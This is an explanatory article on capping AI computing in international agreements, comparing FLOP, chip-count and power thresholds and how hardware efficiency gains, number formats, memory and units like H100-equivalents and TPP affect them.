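# Indexing power and chip-count thresholds in AI agreements to hardware efficiency gains

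## What a cap on AI computing limits

A cap on AI computing limits how much computing power a company or country may use to build or run artificial intelligence. Its proponents are mostly researchers and campaigners who fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and who see hardware as the one ingredient of AI that governments can control. Software can cross borders for free, but the chips behind advanced AI are expensive and almost all come from a few factories. An international agreement could therefore allow each party a set number of chips, or of megawatts of AI hardware, and require permission or monitoring for anything beyond that. Because chips keep improving, the same number of chips or megawatts does more computation each year. An index is a rule that moves the limit when some measured quantity, such as chip efficiency, changes.

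### From chips and watts to a training run

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, while processing an enormous body of data. Training runs on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Running the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of chip. One H100 costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a laptop is very unlikely to contain one.

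FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, while FLOP/s measures how many it performs per second. The notation can be confusing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed.

A chip's rate also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits usually allow more operations per second, so a figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without the number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Its draft treaty counts a training run's operations in two ways, as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and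 as the raw number in whatever format the developer used, and takes the higher figure so that a developer can't lower the count by switching formats.

Four quantities then determine the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that rate achieved × seconds of running

The share is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, from memory or from each other. Power enters by substitution. Energy efficiency is computing rate per unit of power, so the number of chips times the rate of each equals the power supply times the efficiency:

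total FLOP = watts × FLOP/s per watt × share achieved × seconds of running

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which works out to roughly a trillion FLOP/s per watt. At half their rated speed, the chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks, and 10²⁷ in more than six years. All three totals have been proposed as legal thresholds, so a 10-megawatt data center could be an urgent concern or nearly irrelevant, depending on which threshold governments adopt.

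### One run, one cluster, one country

Most proposals limit the total operations in a single training run. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, attribute this preference to the observation that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. The correlation is loose, but a drafter can specify a number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities.

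A limit on the size of a cluster, meaning a group of chips that work together, restricts how fast a training run can go, mainly to make forbidden runs impractically slow. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (the computing rate of 16 H100s) outside monitored facilities. They estimate that 16 H100s running at full rated speed would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years.

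Such a rule needs a definition of "together". Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network joins them to perform work jointly. A separate memory ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes is meant to make it harder to spread a run over many small clusters.

It is still unclear how serious that evasion is. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to work at Google DeepMind that trained models across distant machines with about a hundredth of the data traffic previously needed, and they doubt that limits on networking will hold for long. An Astral Codex Ten essay, however, put the largest successful decentralised run at that time at about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, far below the scale that worries drafters.

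A cap on a country's total computing capacity is the bluntest kind of limit. It restricts how many training runs can go on at once and how many copies of a finished model can work in parallel, however the owners use the chips. It also affects how fast a government that left an agreement could build a large system. None of the main proposals sets a number for this cap. The closest measures are chip production caps, which Koopmanschap and Barten find in the plans of both Al Ramiah and Scher, but these slow the growth of the world's chip stock without specifying who holds it.

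### Bans, licences and the proposed numbers

Thresholds also differ in their legal consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten call a threshold strict if the agreement forbids anything above it, and regulated if activity above it requires a licence or monitoring. An agreement can have both kinds.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which they think may take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. They would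 also track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement impossible to verify. The coalition would start with export controls against states that stay outside. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and exposing some secrets to inspectors, but they think the alternative is worse.

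Two other plans have similar aims. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, sets out measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hard global limits on computation, backed by controls built into the chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, these and two more specify thresholds:

| Proposal | Forbidden: training total | Forbidden: rate | Regulated: training total | Regulated: rate or cluster |
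|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | none | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |

The last row does not match its source. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the figures cited in regulatory proposals, and they say that crossing it leads to "higher scrutiny", not a ban.

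Aguirre's numbers are right, but a reader of the table might misunderstand what they cover. The ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the rate at which a system computes its outputs, so it limits inference but not the size of a training cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's regulated tier as licensing, but in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a run above 10²⁵ FLOP only has to be registered with the government, while a fast-networked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor" that can withhold further computation.

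The comparison's numbers for Scher and colleagues match the treaty text, but its label, "monitoring", understates the restrictions. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list.

The loosest ban allows a thousand times as much computing as the strictest, and the difference reflects strategy more than any measurement of danger. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP, more than had been used to train any system when the essay appeared, so that the cap would stop the next systems and leave existing ones alone. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the leading models of August 2025 (they cite DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴) to leave a margin for better training methods, and they write that their figures "should still be treated only as guesses". Miotti's proposals have changed greatly in a short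 time. In *Taking Control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they describe as around the size of ChatGPT, and Scholefield and colleagues record a treaty proposal by the same pair with a threshold of 10²¹.

No international agreement capping AI computing is in force as of December 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat all the agreements they compare as proposals, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not exist. The thresholds that have legal force are domestic or regional, and crossing them triggers duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk" but does not forbid training them.

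### Why drafters might prefer megawatts or chips

Most of these thresholds are in FLOP, and an inspector can't measure total FLOP from outside a building. The same rack of chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or sit idle, so the inspector has to find out what ran on it and for how long. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer reports the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP before a monitored run begins, and inspectors get physical access to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a less laborious method, in which a tamper-proof processor beside each chip issues "receipts" for the operations that went into a model and an auditor adds them up. That hardware does not exist yet, and they expect it to need several years of research.

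Counting chips is simpler. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a treaty body could follow each chip from the factory to its destination. Scher and colleagues also propose that every party submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

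Another advantage of limiting power is that outsiders can estimate it without anyone's consent. A hall that draws 10 megawatts must shed 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the cooling towers or large chillers this requires look out of place on so small a building, and that satellites can spot them. Utility records would also show the load, if the utility cooperates. A government that distrusts the other side has good reason to want a limit it can check by satellite or inventory, even if that limit is only a proxy for the computation it cares about.

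However, the computing rate that a power cap or chip count allows rises as hardware improves. A power cap fixes the watts in the second equation above but not the FLOP/s per watt, and a plain chip count fixes the number of chips but not the speed of each one. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Part of that tenfold gap probably comes from shorter number formats rather than from better performance at the same precision. Even so, on Aguirre's figures, a treaty that limited only the number of chips, to 1,000, would permit about ten times the computing rate once the owner replaced H100s with B200s.

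A threshold in FLOP/s has the opposite problem. The computation it permits stays fixed, but, as Aguirre acknowledges, faster hardware brings smaller and smaller clusters over the threshold, and eventually perhaps single chips, which are much harder to find. Under a physical cap, inspectors keep looking for halls of the same size with the same number of chips, while the computation inside them grows.

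## How fast a fixed cap loosens

Under a power cap, if the energy efficiency of AI hardware grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

permitted rate = power cap × starting efficiency × gᵗ

A drafter who wants the permitted rate to stay where it started has to shrink the cap in inverse proportion:

power cap after t years = original cap ÷ gᵗ

The same holds for a cap on chip count, with performance per chip in place of efficiency. Small differences in g matter a lot because they compound. A cap permits twice the original computation after about two years and eight months if g is 1.3 a year, but in less than eighteen months if g is 1.6.

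### The measured rates

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compared leading accelerators by rated speed per watt, using 16-bit numbers, and found that efficiency had historically risen about 40% a year, doubling about every two years. In October 2024 the most efficient was Meta's in-house MTIA chip, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, while the H100 reached 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview with entries up to September 2026, still puts the rate at roughly 40% a year.

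Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured whole sites instead. They collected public data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they came online between January 2019 and March 2025. They calculated efficiency by dividing each system's rated 16-bit speed by its data center's peak power, including cooling. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Speed per chip in the leading systems grew faster, by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.5 to 1.7).

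The two efficiency estimates are less independent than they look. Owners reported a power figure for only 15% of the systems in the dataset. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by the chip's rated power, then by 2.03 for other computer equipment, then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses that falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. Because the 2.03 multiplier is the same for every chip, the efficiency trend comes mostly from chip data sheets, with a small contribution from better cooling. The calculated power figures agree closely with the reported ones where both exist, but the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and less than 4% of Google's chips.

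Treaty drafters also have to choose a rate for performance per chip. Pilz and colleagues cite 1.38 times a year at 16-bit precision for AI chips in general, and they think the leading systems improved faster because their owners mostly bought leading chips. Drafters should probably plan for the faster rate of 1.6, since a party close to its limit has a strong incentive to fill its allowance with the fastest chips it can get.

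### Two caps after five years

Suppose a treaty caps a site at 100 megawatts and the owner fills it with H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate uses a round figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking, so the site holds about 100,000 chips. If a second treaty instead caps the site at 100,000 chips, both start from the same computing rate.

| Cap | Yearly growth | Permitted after five years, in H100-equivalents | Cap that would hold computation constant |
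|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 1.34 per watt | 430,000 | 23 MW |
| 100 MW | 1.4 per watt | 540,000 | 19 MW |
| 100,000 chips | 1.6 per chip | 1,050,000 | 9,500 chips |

Over five years, the uncertainty in the rates becomes large. Across the confidence interval for efficiency, the 100 MW site would hold between 305,000 and about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The chip-count cap would permit between 760,000 and 1.4 million.

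One kilowatt per H100 is probably too low. xAI's Colossus, the largest known system in March 2025, ran 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s on an estimated 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100 MW powers about 67,000 chips, and the later totals for the power cap also fall by a third. The caps in the last column stay the same because they depend only on growth.

Rubin, which Nvidia is now bringing into full production, gives a rough check on these trends. It arrives a little over three and a half years after the H100 began to sell in quantity. Over that time, the trends would multiply performance per watt by about 3 and performance per chip by more than 5. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site. The table compares them with H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, with speeds in quadrillions of operations per second.

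| Number format | One H100 | One Rubin | Gain per chip | Gain per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 4-bit | 1.98 (no 4-bit mode, so 8-bit rate) | 35 | 17.7 times | 10.6 times |

Rubin falls short of both trends at 16 bits but beats both by a wide margin at 8 bits. Part of the gain per 100 MW also comes from power-management software, which Nvidia says lets a site hold up to 40% more chips. Without that 40%, the gains in the last column would be about 1.7, 3.8 and 7.6.

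So the number format now matters more than the choice between 1.34 and 1.4. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds because they couldn't establish when developers had moved to 8 bits, and this made little difference to the trends up to early 2025. But while an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, a Rubin is more than four times as fast. An index built on 16-bit speed would therefore capture less than half of the improvement available to a developer who trains at 8 bits. It is harder to say whether the 4-bit row should count, because Nvidia lists a 4-bit rate for training but developers usually don't disclose which formats they use. The gains from shorter numbers must end eventually, because a number needs at least one bit, but there will probably be more of them during the life of a treaty signed today.

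### Sixteen chips

The same arithmetic applies to the smallest clusters that a treaty covers. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has notes on a draft treaty with the same 16-chip threshold as the one by Scher and colleagues. In the notes, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP also takes two years on 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed. The drafters accept that people could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips.

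If the threshold had been 16 chips of any kind, it would have failed quickly. Sixteen chips five times as fast as an H100 would finish the forbidden run in under five months, and if chip speed grows 1.6 times a year, such chips arrive in about three and a half years. Rubin is already more than five times as fast as an H100. Under the same assumptions, 16 Rubin chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 20 hours and 10²⁴ in 12 weeks.

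The draft avoids this by setting the threshold in H100-equivalents, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as each one gets faster. Scher and colleagues chose the unit because they consider operations per second the most relevant measure of a chip, ahead of memory. They also say that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A plain chip count would first require defining that boundary.

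### Why a chip count loosens faster

A chip's speed is its power draw times its efficiency, so a maker can raise it by making the chip more efficient or by making it bigger and giving it more power. Either change loosens a cap on the number of chips, but only efficiency gains loosen a cap on power. In the figures from Pilz and colleagues, speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year and efficiency grew 1.34-fold, which implies that power per chip in the leading systems grew by roughly a fifth each year.

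That fifth is largely under the makers' control. Better efficiency takes new manufacturing processes and designs, which Nvidia and its rivals pursue anyway because electricity is scarce, but putting more silicon in each chip is partly a packaging decision. The rate of 1.6 comes from years when nobody had a legal reason to use fewer chips. Under a binding limit on chip count, every buyer would want the largest chip available and makers would presumably make larger ones, so the historical rate may well be an underestimate.

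The gap between the two caps can also shrink, as it did with the latest generation. According to Tom's Hardware, a Rubin chip trains with 4-bit numbers 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which began selling in late 2024. In Nvidia's tests, the conventional power allowance for a rack of 72 chips rose only from 125 kilowatts for the GB200 to 136 for Rubin. Nearly all of the gain per chip came from efficiency, so over about two years a cap on chip count would have loosened by a factor of 3.5 and a cap on rack power by a factor of 3.2.

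A chip count also needs a definition of a chip. Factories print circuits on a silicon wafer and cut it into pieces called dies, and a maker can mount several dies in one package, which buyers treat as a single chip. Nvidia's Rubin package contains two large processor dies. The company's specification lists 12 chips in that package, eight of them stacks of memory, and 1,296 in a full rack of 72 packages, including memory and other processors. For marketing reasons, Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would name the rack NVL144, after its 144 processor dies, then went back in January 2026 to NVL72, after its packages. A treaty limit of 100,000 "chips" would allow 100,000 Rubin packages if it counted packages, but 50,000 if it counted processor dies.

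Counting dies would close most of this loophole. The area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure limits the size of a die, and each of Rubin's two processor dies is already about that large. Makers could no longer double a party's allowance by joining two dies together. But each die would still get faster as designs and manufacturing improve, and shorter number formats would multiply its speed.

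A cap on chip count allows more computing power whenever buyers shift to faster models, even without new packaging tricks. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. Average speed per chip therefore rose by about a fifth in three months.

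### Which watts

A megawatt is better defined than a chip, but a treaty still has to specify where to measure it. Epoch AI estimates that in a site full of GB200 systems at peak operation, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the accelerators inside them, all the computer equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computer equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much as its accelerators. A cap of 100 MW at the grid connection would allow about 41 MW of accelerators, while a cap of 100 MW on the accelerators would allow a site of 244 MW. This difference equals about three years of efficiency gains.

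If the cap applies at the grid connection, an operator can also gain computation by wasting less power. Nvidia says that liquid cooling has brought the ratio of site power to computer power down to 1.25 for its previous generation and 1.1 for Rubin. The drop from 1.25 to 1.1 lets a site run about 14% more equipment on the same power. Little further gain is possible, because the ratio can't go below one.

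Another choice is whether a cap counts rated power or drawn power. A chip's rating is the most it draws at full load, and real workloads often draw less. Data centers have traditionally reserved enough electricity for every rack to hit its maximum at once, so some of the supply goes unused. Nvidia's power-management software moves the unused share to other racks. In Nvidia's tests, this cut the power reserved for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without slowing the work, so 35% more racks fit into the same supply. Those tests ran finished models, but training keeps chips closer to full load and, according to Nvidia's guidance for operators, leaves less headroom. A cap meant mainly to limit training would therefore loosen by less than 35% this way.

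Each way of measuring power has a weakness. If the treaty limits average power over a year, an operator can idle for months and then run a training job at double the limit. If it limits the total rated power of all the chips, operators gain nothing by packing more racks into the same power supply, but makers could ship chips with a low rating and owners could raise the chips' power limit later in software. Peak power at the grid connection is probably the best measure, because outsiders have some chance of checking it. A drafter who chooses it should allow for a one-time gain of up to 40% from tighter packing, on top of the yearly improvement in chips.

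Neither physical cap limits how well the owner uses the hardware. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve 40% of the rated speed, and the treaty notes assume 50%. Going from 40% to 50% allows a run 25% larger on the same equipment. For finished models, the room for improvement seems larger. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that software raised output per watt by up to five times in a single month on one model, DeepSeek V4. That is a vendor's best case, but independent figures point in the same direction. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. An index based on rated speed would leave out gains like these, as well as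 algorithmic progress.

### The best chip or the average one

An index of chip efficiency has to be based on a particular chip or mix of chips. The average chip in use can be years behind the best chip on sale, so basing the index on one rather than the other can give a very different cap.

Buyers switch to new chips quickly, but in bursts. Epoch AI tracked purchases quarterly from 2023 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year. The figure barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell's share of spending on AI chips rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later, while the share of the H100 and H200 fell from half to 1%. These figures are for dollars, not watts, but an efficiency index based on average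 purchases would probably follow a similar path.

The chips now in use are unusually new. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that pace had always held, 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old, and the average chip would lag only slightly behind the best. But a treaty that capped computation would end this growth. Owners would then buy new chips mainly to replace old ones, and the average age of the chips in use would rise.

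Suppose the average chip is three years behind the best. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year, the best chip is 2.4 to 2.7 times as efficient as the average one. If the index follows the average, a party that uses only the newest chips can run 2.4 to 2.7 times the intended computation. If the index follows the best chip, a party with an average fleet can run only about 40% of the intended amount until it buys replacements.

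A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs should index its cap to the best chip rather than the average, because allowing too much computing power is the more serious error. This rule is also easier to administer, since makers publish the specifications of their best chips. An average requires a full inventory from every party, and a party could lower it by keeping obsolete chips on its books.

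The serious objection to indexing a power cap to the best chip is that not every party can buy that chip. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, according to Pilz and colleagues. An index that followed the world's best chip would have tightened China's power cap to offset faster chips that American export controls kept it from buying. China would hardly accept that in a treaty it was supposed to lead with the United States. Even without export controls, the most efficient chip may not be for sale, as in 2024, when it was Meta's in-house MTIA.

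Drafters could instead give each party its own index, based on the chips it owns. That would remove the unfairness and most of the error, but inspectors would need to know the type and number of each party's chips. With that information they could add up the computing rate directly, and the treaty would no longer need a cap in megawatts.

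## Counting chips by performance: H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Adding up the computing rates of different chips requires a common unit. Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent, while US export rules on AI chips use total processing performance (TPP), a newer unit similar to the MTOPS and Weighted TeraFLOPS used in US supercomputer controls. Scher and colleagues define their 16-chip limit in both H100-equivalents and TPP, treating them as interchangeable. The two units agree for the H100, but possible readings of the draft differ by more than a factor of two for Nvidia's Rubin.

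### How TPP works

Nearly all the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate, and a chip's MacTOPS is how many trillion it can perform per second at most. The H100 has 528 arithmetic units, each of which can do 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, that comes to roughly 494.5 MacTOPS. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on data sheets, so Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s.

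TPP multiplies this rate by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

For the H100 at 16 bits:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The formula includes the bit length because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same as before apart from rounding. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the American rule uses the highest value. The formula in the draft agreement doesn't specify a format.

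Both the rule and the draft exclude "sparse" rates. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, and its data sheets often advertise the doubled speed. Using the sparse figure for the H100 would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value.

The draft defines one H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100 SXM, the version built for large servers. The version sold as a plug-in card is about a quarter slower. The draft calls any cluster above its 16-chip limit a "covered chip cluster". That limit equals 253,184 TPP (16 × 15,824), or 15,824 trillion FLOP/s (16 × 989).

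The draft uses the number 15,824 for both a single chip's rate times 16 bits and the combined rate of 16 chips. The two values are equal only because both multipliers happen to be 16. A reader who mistook the combined rate for a TPP would conclude that the draft allows one unmonitored H100 instead of sixteen.

Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and would not be monitored. Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters range from three such servers in one building to machines like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, whose 384 Ascend 910C chips come to about 300 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

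### Conversions that disagree

Others who count in H100-equivalents may define the unit differently from the draft. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI converts chips for its sales data, using each chip's highest rate at 8 bits or more. The draft allows either a 16-bit rate or a TPP. The table below applies all three methods to six chips. Rates are in trillions of operations per second and come from the makers' specifications, except the 4-bit rates of the two Blackwell chips, which come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The TPU is Google's seventh generation, Ironwood.

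| Chip | Rate at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Highest TPP | H100-equivalents by 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 / 1,979 / none | 15,824 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 148 / 296 / none | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 / 4,500 / 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 / 4,500 / 13,500 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 / 4,614 / none | 36,912 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
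| Rubin | 4,000 / 17,500 / 35,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The methods agree as long as halving the bit length doubles the speed. The B300 breaks that pattern at 4 bits. Its 4-bit rate is 1.5 times the B200's, but its 8-bit rate is the same, so its TPP is 1.5 times the B200's, while the two chips count as equal under Epoch AI's method. Rubin breaks the pattern between 16 and 8 bits, so an owner could keep three Rubin chips outside a monitored facility under the draft's 16-bit definition but only one under its TPP definition.

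Under the draft, a cluster's capacity is "based on the sum of per-chip TPP", which suggests that TPP should prevail. But the definition of the unit joins the two measures with "or", and a party that wanted to keep three chips would cite that word.

TPP also assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth half as much as an 8-bit one. If developers can train equally good models with 4-bit numbers, TPP undercounts the chips that are best at 4-bit operations. A single Rubin performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while sixteen H100s together perform fewer than 32 quadrillion at 8 bits, their shortest format. By number of operations alone, one Rubin equals 17.7 H100s and exceeds the draft's limit by itself, although its TPP is only a little over half of that limit.

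The draft counts low-precision operations differently in its limits on training runs and its limit on clusters. The training limits count every operation in full if that gives the higher total, so a 4-bit operation uses as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one. The cluster limit counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which makes an illegal run on unmonitored chips more practical. At half its rated speed, one unmonitored Rubin would perform 10²⁴ operations at 4 bits in about 22 months, slightly faster than sixteen H100s could at 8 bits.

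The choice also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or through smuggling. The United States would gain 21 times as much as China if Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit rate, and 49 times as much at their 4-bit rate. Two governments negotiating equal allowances could therefore agree on every chip count and still differ by more than a factor of two on their relative computing power, if each picked the convention that suited it.

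### Memory

A more basic objection is that no measure of arithmetic speed captures what a chip can do, because chips often wait for data. A language model produces text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and for every new token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) stored at 8 bits each, for a total of 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second for one user. An H20 can read 4 terabytes per second, which allows about 57 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units would be more than 97% idle. The H20 is therefore the better chip for this job, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

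The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. Each pass through the model can then add a token to every user's answer, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the amount of data read from memory stays about the same. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers and the H100 at nearly 300. In practice, the H100 runs out of memory much sooner, because each conversation needs working space and the model leaves only 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes free.

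Nvidia's H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory (141 gigabytes). Every method in the table above would count it as one H100-equivalent, yet *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts its output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Memory speed rose by only 43%, so much of the gain probably came from the extra memory, which lets the chip handle more conversations at once.

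The draft's memory ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes, the total in sixteen H100s, partly addresses this objection. Scher and colleagues adopted it to hinder distributed training, but it also covers chips with a lot of memory and low processing performance. The next table shows how many of each chip an owner could keep in one unmonitored cluster under each test.

| Chip | Limit from TPP | Limit from memory |
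|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 4 | 4 |
| TPU v7 | 6 | 6 |
| Rubin | 1 | 4 |

The lower number applies. The memory test changes nothing for the B200, the B300 and the TPU, because their makers increased memory roughly in step with speed. For the H20, it lowers the limit from 106 chips to 13. A cluster of 106 H20s could read its memory eight times as fast as sixteen H100s could, which would make it very powerful for running trained models. Thirteen H20s read at about the same rate as sixteen H100s.

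The memory test is strict on the H20 as a training chip. Thirteen H20s have about the same arithmetic performance as two H100s, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP that takes two years on sixteen H100s would take around 16 years on them. That strictness is acceptable if the agreement's drafters consider allowing too much computing power worse than allowing too little. The more serious gap is that the test limits the amount of memory but not its speed. Four Rubin chips would pass it even though they read data about 60% faster than sixteen H100s, and only the TPP test excludes them. A maker could design a chip with a small amount of very fast memory and modest arithmetic performance that would pass both tests.

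### A unit for running models

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It estimates how much work a chip could do when running AI agents, as a multiple of Nvidia's GB300, a server version of the B300.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index, compared with 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. In the GB300's usual rack, 72 chips can exchange data at full speed, while a conventional B300 server links only eight. On the index, each GB300 in the rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in the server. The two processors have the same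 design, so no measure of the chip alone can account for this gap.

Nvidia has published figures that support the same conclusion. On a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed, it reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack as for the H200, and it attributes the gain to the link between the rack's 72 chips. This figure is the manufacturer's best case and covers only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Still, the two results together make it hard to argue that H100-equivalents are even a rough measure of a country's ability to run AI agents.

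For the small clusters in the draft agreement, the error is smaller but still large. An owner with four B300s couldn't have a 72-chip rack, so the relevant figure is the capacity of about 13 H100s per chip. The four chips could then do the work of up to about 50 H100s, three times what the 16-chip limit appears to allow. The unit also changes from year to year. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) gives the growth in both inference capacity and 8-bit computing capacity. Dividing the first by the second shows that the average H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

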